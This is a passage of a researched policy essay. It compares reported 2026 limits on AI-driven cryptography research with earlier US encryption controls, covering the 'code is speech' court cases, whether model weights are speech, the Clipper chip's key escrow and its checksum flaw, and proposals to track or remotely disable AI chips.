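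Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement (Anthropic 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks. Both planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. They did not mention a pause in research.

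*The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) noted that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dated the private talks to the summer. A Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), also named Google and described rules that the NSA was considering.

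| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | The NSA, OpenAI, Anthropic and British officials, on the record |
| OpenAI and Anthropic are restricting the findings and what their models will do | Both companies, on the record |
| The government asked for a pause | Unnamed people; OpenAI's chief executive has defended the government's role without confirming a request |
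| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all paused | Two unnamed people in Geo News; VandeHei called it unclear whether all did |
| Anthropic paused in October | One unnamed person in Geo News |
| The NSA may require security clearances and a first look at findings, and limit what users can do | Two unnamed people in Geo News |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". His comment makes it more believable that there was a request. Reuters could not establish whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

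Many more articles had appeared by 7 December, but they added little evidence. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, repeated the Reuters account and noted that her outlet had not verified it. Most other commentary that day also relied on the same few reports, whose unnamed sources may overlap.

The accounts differ somewhat on what the companies can do. According to VandeHei, they had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. That fits the joint statement if the weaknesses greatly reduce the compute an attack needs but it still needs a lot. The scope of the pause is also unclear. On 30 November, Anthropic published new research about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum methods. If it had paused in October, the pause did not cover all cryptography research.

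### From paper to data centres

In 1977 the NSA could not have known whom to ask, because anyone with the right training could work on cryptography, and the equipment cost almost nothing. In 2026 the agency could reportedly reach the leading research by talking to three companies. These companies own the models and can restrict their employees' use of them. Their access to compute is hard for a university to match, so compute does make restraint easier to arrange.

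It does not make the restraint last. After a model is trained, finding an attack with it may take little time, as the 60 hours spent on HAWK suggest. Once a comparable open-weight model appears, asking three companies to stop will achieve little.

Rediscovery was possible in the 1970s too. Mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency had secretly worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography by the middle of the decade, and Americans found them independently. In 2026 the question is how far behind foreign AI developers are. One Reuters source cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, quoted the investor Nic Carter's estimate of six to nine months for Chinese open-weight models, but thought the gap was closer to 12 months.

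If American models became able to find these weaknesses in October 2026, the month Anthropic reportedly paused, Chinese developers would catch up in January 2027 on the shortest estimate of 90 days, between April and July on Carter's, and in October on Mowshowitz's. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to replace their own encryption by the end of June, which would be in time on Mowshowitz's estimate but far too late on the shortest one. Most organisations will probably take longer than these two rich companies. The margin looks thin, although the starting date is a guess and the estimates describe general ability rather than skill at code-breaking.

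A pause at American companies does not slow a foreign developer working independently, but it can prevent the theft of attacks the companies would otherwise have found. Intelligence officials reportedly feared that China would steal the companies' work. Mowshowitz thought a pause could gain between a few months and a year or two, and that this might be worthwhile if the consequences of a break were bad enough. But he also pointed out that a thief could steal the model itself and use it to find the attack. And if the companies kept improving their models during the pause, dangerous results could arrive very quickly once the research resumed.

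Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, drew a useful distinction between disclosing attacks and searching for them (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She supported careful disclosure of attacks on systems in use, especially when defenders need time to fix the flaws. She opposed slowing the search for attacks, because other countries can make the same discoveries and because people trust cryptography only after experts have tried hard to break it. The article disclosed her interest as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her argument in their statement, which seems inconsistent if both had stopped the research she was defending.

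Her distinction allows for secrecy about a particular attack while defenders replace what it breaks. Stopping the search for attacks is harder to justify, since defenders would not know what else needs replacing. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, similarly argued that limits on finding weaknesses could leave businesses and the government more exposed. Even a successful delay would not protect messages that foreign governments have already recorded and hope to decrypt later, a risk the NSA warned about.

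The replacements need testing as well. Anthropic's July attack on HAWK exposed a weakness while the scheme was still a candidate, when a weakness is easiest to deal with. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at attacking codes, because the world was just choosing new ones. The lattice research of 30 November had a similar use. According to Goldwasser, it produced a quantum attack on certain lattices, but the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use. A broad pause would stop such tests just as the NSA was telling everyone to hurry to the new methods. A pause limited to attacks on the old methods would avoid some of this harm, but Altman noted that attacks found while testing new algorithms can probably be applied to older ones.

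In the 1970s, the government had export rules and secrecy orders to rely on, although the Justice Department's own lawyers doubted in 1978 that the export rules could constitutionally cover scientific papers. No one has publicly identified a legal basis for the 2026 requests, but that may matter little to the companies. A professor in 1981 could ignore the review scheme and publish, whereas the companies have other reasons to stay on good terms with the NSA, including its reported scrutiny of their unreleased models.

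Researchers in 1981 could also read the study group's recommendations and Davida's dissent before deciding whether to cooperate. In 2026 the talks reportedly stayed secret for months, and AI researchers and cryptographers outside them had no chance to object. The reported clearance rule would go further than the old scheme, since governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. AI companies employ many foreign experts and would have to get exemptions for them or give the work to Americans. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might have their own research classified and lose the right to read it.

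## Court rulings on publishing code, and what they imply for model weights

A researcher could ignore an NSA request without penalty, but anyone who posted encryption code online without an export licence risked prison. In the 1990s three Americans sued to have those licence rules declared unconstitutional. Their lawsuits gave rise to the slogan "code is speech". The only appeals court to rule against the controls withdrew its decision less than five months later, so the popular belief that courts struck them down overstates the law. Model weights are also software that someone may want to publish, so the questions these judges left open affect how far the US government can go in restricting AI models.

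### How American judges treat limits on speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and judges presume that a rule is invalid if it targets what people say. If a rule has another purpose and limits speech only as a side effect, they call it content-neutral and apply a milder test, known as intermediate scrutiny. The test comes from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card. The government must have the constitutional power to make the rule. The rule must also serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

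Requiring a licence to publish is a prior restraint, and judges distrust it even when it is content-neutral. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the best known of the encryption cases, Fletcher (1999) gave two reasons. People who depend on officials for permission start to censor themselves, and officials can hide bias behind unexplained refusals. The Supreme Court therefore expects a licensing system for speech to have the safeguards it listed in *Freedman v. Maryland* in 1965. Officials must decide within a short fixed time, a judge must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case, though judges disagree about whether the last requirement always applies. The government can also win by proving that publication would do direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country, but it did not claim that in Bernstein's case.

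Oddly, a complete ban on a way of speaking may be lawful even when it would be unlawful to require a licence that officials can grant or refuse at their discretion.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer from San Diego, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department said he did not. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and officials classified the diskette as a munition.

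Karn challenged the export rule on his disk of code and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Richey (1996) assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech, but found the rule content-neutral because officials were worried about what the disk could do in a foreign computer. Karn objected that the rule was pointless, since people abroad could already get the code from a printed book or the internet. Richey replied that this was a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which a judge should not second-guess. He thought it rational to treat the disk differently from the book because Karn admitted that the disk was quicker to use.

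Karn appealed, but the Commerce Department took over the export rules before the appeals court decided. According to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* filed by the U.S. Departments of State and Commerce, the court sent the case back in January 1997 without deciding the constitutional questions. It neither reversed nor endorsed Richey's ruling on them.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which convert an input into a fixed-length output that nobody can reverse. His program, Snuffle, turned such a function into a cipher, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. He wanted to publish a paper, a set of instructions in English, and source code that filled less than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all of it, and dropped that requirement for the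 paper only after he sued in February 1995.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein three times, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In April 1996 she held that source code was speech. That December she held that the munitions rules were an unlawful prior restraint, and in August 1997 she held the same of the Commerce Department's new rules. She ordered the government not to enforce the new rules against people who wanted to use, discuss or publish Snuffle, but suspended her order two weeks later while the government appealed.

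On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed with Patel by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher relied on evidence that cryptographers write source code to state a method exactly, much as economists use graphs, and that their colleagues check the method by compiling the code and attacking the result. The government did not rebut this evidence. Fletcher also found the licensing procedures inadequate. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and a rejected applicant could not go to court. Fletcher stressed that her decision was narrow. She did not hold that all software was expressive, and she left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

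Judge T.G. Nelson dissented. He argued that most people who want encryption code want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading the code, so exporting it is more like supplying a tool. The U.S. Departments of State and Commerce had made a related point in Karn's case, that a computer can run source code written in languages such as BASIC and Perl as it stands. That undercuts Fletcher's claim that source code cannot directly control a machine. Fletcher also wrote that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power to license speech. That argument has held up well, since people now direct AI models in ordinary English.

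On 30 September 1999, two weeks after the White House announced that it would lift most of the limits, the court withdrew the decision and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). The rehearing never took place. After the new export rules came out, the court returned the case to Patel. In October 2002 a Justice Department lawyer assured her that officials would not enforce several of the remaining requirements. She dismissed the case in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat, and did not decide whether the new rules were constitutional.

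*Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* (McCullagh, 2003) reported that Bernstein's lawyers complained that the government had repeatedly changed the rules to derail the case. A law blog's account, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), made the same accusation. The timing is consistent with this, since the Commerce Department took over just before one of Patel's rulings and the September 1999 announcement came just before the withdrawal. But the administration also made both changes under heavy pressure from industry, and might have made them without the lawsuit.

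The Ninth Circuit never replaced its withdrawn decision. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* calls Patel's 1997 ruling the leading case on encryption and the First Amendment, but other judges do not have to follow a trial judge's ruling. A surviving appeals court decision would have been most useful to AI companies in California, where several of the largest have their headquarters.

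Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 officials told him that four of his five programs fell under the export controls. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code without a licence, but might need one for the same chapter in electronic form. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people export encryption code overwhelmingly for what it does.

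The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that ruling in April 2000, holding in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas (Martin, 2000). The code's function matters later, when a judge weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. But the January 2000 rules had just replaced the ones Junger was challenging, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether either set was lawful. After Bernstein's case ended, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* treated *Junger* as the leading decision on the right to publish encryption code.

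Martin and Richey disagreed about whether courts should consider evidence that an export control works. Martin wrote that the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". Under his standard, a survey of foreign encryption products would have been evidence against the licence rules. Richey would not consider such evidence. The government gave up most of the limits before any court held it to Martin's standard, so none of these rulings contains a finding on whether the controls worked. The rulings concern what American officials may do to people under American law, and a foreign developer can ignore them.

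### Code that courts protect and still restrict

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), decided a year after Junger's appeal, film studios sued over a website that had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that the First Amendment could protect both source code and object code when one programmer shares it with another. But it still ruled against the publisher. Because the federal law against distributing such programs was aimed at the code's ability to decrypt a disc, the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. If the encryption cases had continued, the government might have won them in the same way.

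The most recent test involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files anyone with a 3D printer can use to make a plastic pistol with no serial number. In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to anyone in the state who is not registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. The company and a gun-rights group sued, and the parties spent years arguing over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey.

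On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, ruled for the state in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel that some code counts as speech, but that purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use does not. People who want the First Amendment's protection must show that the restricted use of their code communicates ideas. Krause rejected Martin's comparison between code and a musical score, because playing music is always expressive and running a program often is not. She also used the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank is not speech, even if it is the most instructive way to teach someone how to do it.

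Defense Distributed lost largely because its complaint listed types of file without explaining what they contained or how people used them. It declined the trial judge's offer to let it add those details. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that gun files are never speech, as Josh C pointed out for a firearms audience in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even concluded that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code, provided that judges found the code expressive enough.

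The Third Circuit refused a rehearing in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August, having objected in its *Application for Extension* (2026) to having to prove file by file that its code was expressive. In September the Court told New Jersey to respond to the petition, but had not yet decided to hear the case (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). If the justices take it, they could decide whether a judge should consider what code does before or after calling it speech, which would matter a great deal for model weights.

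### Whether weights are speech

Training sets a model's weights, so nobody writes them by hand, and nobody can read them. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) made the fullest case that weights are therefore not speech. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was answering a comment to the Commerce Department led by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. The comment warned that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein replied that a programmer can quickly understand a small model's source code, but even an expert learns nothing from looking at a list of its weights. Their main use is to make a computer run the model.

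The Third Circuit ruling did not mention AI models, but Krause listed the facts a judge should consider, and they show how far a typical weights file is from Bernstein's program:

| What a judge would ask | Bernstein's source code | A published weights file |
|---|---|---|
| What is it, technically? | A few pages of text in the language C | Often billions of numbers |
| How do people use it? | They read it, or complete and compile it | They run it, retrain it or analyse it by computer |
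| Who is communicating with whom? | One cryptographer with others | A developer with its users, or one researcher with others |
| What is it for? | To demonstrate a method and mock a regulation | Mostly to perform tasks, sometimes to let others check a result |
| What does it convey? | A way to build a cipher | Almost nothing without a computer |

The middle rows are the hardest for Rozenshtein's argument. Fletcher's decision depended partly on peer review, in which cryptographers compile each other's code to test it. AI researchers use weights in a similar way. If a scientist reports that a small model has learned to deceive its users, other scientists need the weights to check that particular model. Rozenshtein would presumably answer with another of Kerr's examples, which he quotes with approval. Kerr argues that a new padlock is not speech, even though handing it to someone may be the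 best way to explain it.

That example is a stronger argument against the claim that all weights are speech than against protecting the scientist's file, which is the evidence for a published finding. Nor does it settle the matter that people can't read the file, because the Second Circuit was willing to protect object code, which hardly anyone reads. A judge could reasonably protect the scientist's file and refuse to protect a company's release of a general-purpose chatbot, even though both are lists of numbers.

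Civil liberties groups also have an argument that does not depend on anyone reading the weights. In a 2026 essay against the June order on AI models, the EFF argued that free expression requires access to the tools people use to communicate and innovate. It added that export controls are easy to abuse, especially when the government imposes them without clear and fair standards. The EFF, which represented Bernstein, also credited lawsuits from his era with helping to establish that code is speech, but did not mention that the Ninth Circuit withdrew its decision in his case.

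A right to useful tools is hard to limit, since a 3D printer is a useful tool too. The complaint about standards is stronger, because unlimited official discretion was the main fault Fletcher found in the encryption rules. Rozenshtein also accepts part of the argument about access. He notes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though he thinks the game's object code is not itself speech. Limits that stop people from using a model might violate their rights in the same way. He would also apply the First Amendment to someone who publishes weights to protest AI regulation, though he thinks the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

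### A weights file, a hosted model and a chip

Suppose the government required a licence before anyone could post the weights of a model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The rule would look content-neutral, because it would depend on the amount of compute and not on any idea in the model. Limiting it to exports would not avoid the First Amendment, at least on Fletcher's reasoning, because the right belongs to the speaker and a post on the internet reaches readers at home and abroad. If a judge found that the weights were speech, written criteria, a firm deadline and a right to go to court would give the government a much better chance than it had with the encryption rules.

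The judge would then have to choose between accepting the President's view that publishing the weights was dangerous, as Richey would, and requiring evidence, as Martin would. Under Martin's approach, the availability of comparable open-weight models from China would weaken the case for the rule.

An exemption for printed material, like the one in the encryption rules, would not help a publisher of model weights, because a model with seven billion weights, printed at 500 to a page, would fill 14 million pages. The source code used to train a model and papers about the model are much closer to what Bernstein published, and Rozenshtein distinguishes them from weights for that reason.

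A developer that offers a hosted model, which customers use over the internet, is not publishing code, so the "code is speech" cases give it little support. Its customers may have a better claim, because they use the model to write and to look things up. Rozenshtein points out that most people use hosted or closed models and do not need the weights. This makes a limit on publishing weights less of a burden, but it strengthens the customers' claim by making a limit on hosted models more of one. The June 2026 order restricting foreign nationals' use of certain Anthropic models was a limit on hosted models. A rule that only required cloud companies to identify their customers would mainly raise privacy law questions.

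A chip communicates nothing, so its seller can hardly claim a free-speech right to export it. In Bernstein's case, the government argued that its encryption rules were general laws that happened to affect speech. Fletcher disagreed, but gave building permits as an example of such a law. A city can require a permit for every building, including a newspaper's printing plant, without censoring the newspaper. An export licence for chips is much more like a building permit than like the encryption rules.

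Officials could still punish a newspaper they disliked by refusing it the permit, and the newspaper could then sue. Anthropic has brought this kind of claim in *Anthropic v. Department of War*. According to the EFF, which filed a brief supporting the company, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it publicly refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. A court has blocked the sanctions for now. Because the case is about retaliation, the judge need not decide whether weights are speech. A chip maker could make the same argument if officials refused it a licence because of something its chief executive had said.

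## Security analyses of access built in for governments: key escrow and AI-chip controls

An export licence applies once, when a company ships a product. In 1993 the US government tried a control that would last beyond the sale, by building police access into the encryption device. Some members of Congress now want AI chips to report their location, and perhaps to stop running without a valid licence. Most of the evidence on the risks of such controls comes from engineers who examined the designs before many people depended on them.

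### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a box that sat between a telephone and its handset and used the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard to encrypt calls to anyone with a matching box. Matt Blaze, who was then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, later recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials feared criminals would use the box to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative and AT&T agreed to switch. The government announced the new design, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. As an incentive, it offered to let companies export products that contained the chip.

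Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, used 80-bit keys, which gave it about 17 million times as many possible keys as the older standard. The NSA kept the cipher secret, which worried cryptographers. In *Key Escrowing Today*, Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid explained that secrecy stopped people from building a version of Skipjack without police access. Both had a stake in the project. Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, belonged to a group that had reviewed the cipher for the government and found no significant risk of a hidden weakness. Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST.

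The access worked like this:

1. A computer in a secure facility loaded each new chip with a serial number and an 80-bit "unit key" of its own.
2. The computer split the unit key into two parts and gave one to NIST and the other to the Treasury Department. Each part alone looked like random bits and gave no clue to the key. Anyone with both could rebuild it.
3. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh session key, which encrypted the conversation.
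4. Each chip also sent a 128-bit "access field". It contained the session key, encrypted with the unit key (80 bits), the serial number (32 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), a short number computed from other data to reveal tampering. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared.
5. The receiving chip checked the field and refused to decrypt the call if the check failed.
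6. Police with a wiretap order intercepted the call and used the family key to read the serial number. They sent the number to NIST and the Treasury, combined the two parts they got back, and used the unit key to recover the session key.

A unit key could open any call from that telephone, including calls outside the period of the court order. Denning and Smid said that police would have to erase the key when the order ended and that the two agencies would keep audit records. In a briefing for the White House two months before the announcement, the FBI's director, Sessions (1993), also warned about the full list of unit keys, writing that "compromise of the list could allow unauthorized access".

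### A checksum that was too short

The NSA lent Blaze a card containing a newer chip with the same access system and agreed that he could publish what he found. He wanted to know what stopped a user from sending a false access field. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could test only the checksum, not whether the encrypted session key was genuine.

In Blaze's tests, the card's checksum caught a valid field with a single bit changed and a field left over from an earlier session key. But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. A user could try random fields on a card until it accepted one, then send that one. The recipient's device would work normally, but police who intercepted the message would recover a useless key.

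Denning and Smid put the search at about 42 minutes, or 26 tries a second. At that speed, a 32-bit checksum would have taken about five years. But the serial number and the encrypted session key already filled the other 112 bits, so a longer checksum would have needed a longer field. They replied that the attack was useless for telephone calls, because AT&T's device hung up if a valid field did not arrive quickly. They also said that later cards would lock after too many false fields. Their answer was fair for telephones, but a 42-minute delay hardly mattered for email, and the lock was still only planned.

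Blaze's attack let users evade police wiretaps while keeping the strong cipher the government had designed for them. It gave eavesdroppers no new way to read anyone's messages, so it counts against the feasibility of Clipper more than its safety. Denning and Smid also conceded that people intent on avoiding wiretaps could simply use other encryption. The checksum mattered only if those people wanted to talk to ordinary Clipper users.

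AT&T's telephone security device, which contained the Clipper chip, had very few customers. The FBI's briefing proposed that the government buy 9,000 of the devices for about $1,000 each, mainly with money from confiscated property. In the caption to a photograph of one, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, Blaze wrote that the government was the only major customer and that most of the devices it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years. No company other than AT&T built a full product around the chip. According to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*, each programmed chip cost $26 and the project was defunct by 1996.

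*The New York Times* reported Blaze's finding at the top of its front page in 1994, but he doubted that it caused Clipper to fail. Software could already encrypt at almost no cost, while Clipper required customers to buy special hardware with an unpopular feature. A longer checksum would have fixed the flaw without giving anyone a reason to buy the device. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a later academic history, gives most weight to the technology industry's argument that key escrow would hold back the industry's growth abroad.

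### The case against exceptional access

By 1997 the government was promoting "key recovery", a broader form of escrow that could work in software and let private companies hold the keys. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), eleven computer scientists, including Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, examined whether any such system could be secure. They set aside the details of particular products and looked at what governments wanted all of them to do. In a second edition (1998), they identified three demands that ordinary businesses did not make: police must be able to get keys without the user's knowledge, everyone must take part, and the keys must be available at any hour within a very short time.

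Demands for secret and fast access to keys each remove a common safeguard. A business that keeps a spare key to its own files can lock it in a bank vault, and the employee who owns the files will usually know when someone takes it out. With secret access, the person most likely to notice a mistake or a theft doesn't know the key has been used. US rules at the time gave key holders two hours to answer a request, during which they would have to confirm that the caller was a police officer, check the court order, find the right key, send it securely and record what they had done. More than 17,000 American police agencies might make such requests, not counting foreign ones.

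Abelson and colleagues expected the system to be complex, mainly because it would involve so many people and products, and complexity leads to errors. They cited Clipper, which had flaws even though the NSA, perhaps the most capable cryptographic organisation in the world, had designed it. The key holders would also attract thieves, because one successful break-in could expose the secrets of a whole company or of every customer.

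Splitting a key between two holders, as Clipper did, makes theft harder. But it at least doubles the cost of holding keys, and the police still need a quick way to combine the parts. The plans for Clipper show how speed could weaken the safeguards. In the first version, the two agencies kept their parts on floppy disks in safes, and officers carried them to the police. Denning and Smid described a final version in which computers would send the parts electronically, so that police could decrypt calls within two hours of asking. They listed many protections, including rules that no single person could operate the system, but did not assess how well these would work.

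All eleven returned to the subject in 2015 with four more experts, after FBI director James Comey and British prime minister David Cameron had called for access to encrypted messages and phones. By then many messaging services had adopted "forward secrecy", in which software creates a new key for each conversation and deletes it afterwards, so someone who later breaks into a server cannot read old messages. In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) explained why escrow conflicts with forward secrecy. If a system attached to each message a copy of its key, locked with the escrow holder's public key, anyone who stole the holder's private key could open every message whose key had been locked that way. They concluded that all known methods of giving a third party the keys had this problem.

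The same deleted key is often used to check that nobody has altered a message, so anyone who obtained it could forge messages as well as read them. This is a serious defect in a system for gathering evidence.

Access for foreign governments was possibly the hardest problem. A British company whose messaging service has Chinese users might face demands from both countries. If only the United States held the keys, German and French customers would have good reason to buy other products. If every country held keys, users would be exposed to the least trustworthy government. Abelson and colleagues did not propose a solution and said that governments should provide one before anybody designed the system.

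These studies have limits as evidence. The same small group wrote all of them, and most of its members had opposed government access for years. They made a technical case about the drawbacks, put numbers on few of the risks, and left others to judge the benefits for the police. But a real case already supported their more general point about hidden access. Outsiders had used wiretapping features in a Greek telephone network to spy on senior officials.

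### A narrower kind of access

Comey said he wanted a "front door" governed by court orders, and he wanted engineers to deal with the security risks while designing a product. One version covers only phones and computers that the police have seized. An officer with a warrant would read an identifying number from a locked phone and ask the manufacturer to unlock the phone. Many employers already keep spare keys to their staff's laptops for similar reasons.

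This proposal avoids several objections to government access to messages. A phone has to keep the key to its stored data anyway, so forward secrecy is not at stake. Police would have to seize each phone, which makes secret mass surveillance much harder, and they would not need an answer within minutes.

Abelson and colleagues replied that the manufacturer would still need to reliably recognise thousands of police agencies worldwide and confirm that each lawfully held the phone it wanted unlocked. If police had to send phones to the manufacturer, it would have to protect its unlocking keys for many years. A separate key for each country would not help with travellers' phones, which matter in terrorism cases. If the hardware had a flaw, repairing millions of phones could be impossible.

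Manufacturers already protect some very valuable keys, including the ones that approve software updates, so a defender could argue that one more is manageable. But attackers have stolen such keys from legitimate companies and used them to disguise malicious software, as Abelson and colleagues noted, and an unlocking key would probably be used much more often. The 2015 analysis shows that narrow access would be difficult and risky, but its case against such access is less complete than its case against escrow for messages. Much would depend on how often the police used the system and how quickly they expected an answer.

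### Four controls inside an AI chip

The mildest proposal for AI chips is location verification. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. The signature proves which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance. The server also measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 ms, the signal had at most 5 ms to travel each way:

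200 km/ms × (10 ms ÷ 2) = 1,000 km

The chip must therefore be within 1,000 km of the server, and is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. Every extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 km to the possible distance. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light does in a cable, so as long as the key stays inside the chip, the chip can appear farther away than it is but not nearer.

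If a server in Singapore times a chip's replies, it can tell whether the chip is too close to be in China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away, so a signal would take at least 20 ms to travel there and back through fibre. A 10 ms reply rules out China, but the chip could be in Singapore or Malaysia. Servers in several cities could narrow down the location. Land borders are harder, because a chip in northern Vietnam and another just inside China would reply in almost the same time. A chip that never replies might have been smuggled, or it might be broken or unplugged, and someone would have to check in person.

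Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) favour tracking AI chips to keep them from terrorists and hostile states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they made a similar distinction between well-defined technical problems and open-ended ones. They listed adding location checks to a chip's built-in software among the well-defined problems, and enforcing the export rules and confirming that owners had scrapped their old chips among the open-ended ones.

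Usage reporting would go further by collecting information on how much work a chip does, or what kind. Sastry and colleagues discussed methods that might let an inspector confirm facts about a large training run without seeing the data or the model. They still listed threats to personal privacy and leaks of commercial secrets among the main risks of compute governance, and recommended excluding small-scale computing.

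An expiring operating licence would let a chip run only if it had a recent permission signed by the manufacturer or a government office. Remote disabling would stop a chip when it received a command. A smuggler could block that command by keeping the chip off the internet, but an expiring licence would eventually run out on the same chip. Expiring licences are therefore better at stopping smuggled chips, but they are also riskier for lawful owners, whose chips could stop because the licensing office had a fault or was under attack.

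### What companies have built

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters in 2025 that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Foster planned a bill to require tracking and to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* noted that the claim about existing technology covered only tracking, not disabling chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cited two unnamed sources who said that Google's parent company, Alphabet, already tracked its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft.

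By December 2025 Nvidia had developed software that estimates which country a chip is in, and had demonstrated it privately. The software was an optional update for customers and relied on security features already in the chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that the company still opposed a legal requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

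The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigned for the bill, answered that Nvidia had described software location checks as "technically feasible to develop" and that working prototypes existed on Nvidia's H100 chips. Trade associations had demanded that the technology be validated at a global scale before any law required it. The fund objected that nobody could do this without first installing the technology widely.

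Foster later said that Nvidia had been more positive in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relayed an interview he gave to *MIT Technology Review* that November. He recalled that in technical discussions the company's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not reply to the magazine's request for comment. The account comes from one politician who wants the law, so it would be weak evidence by itself.

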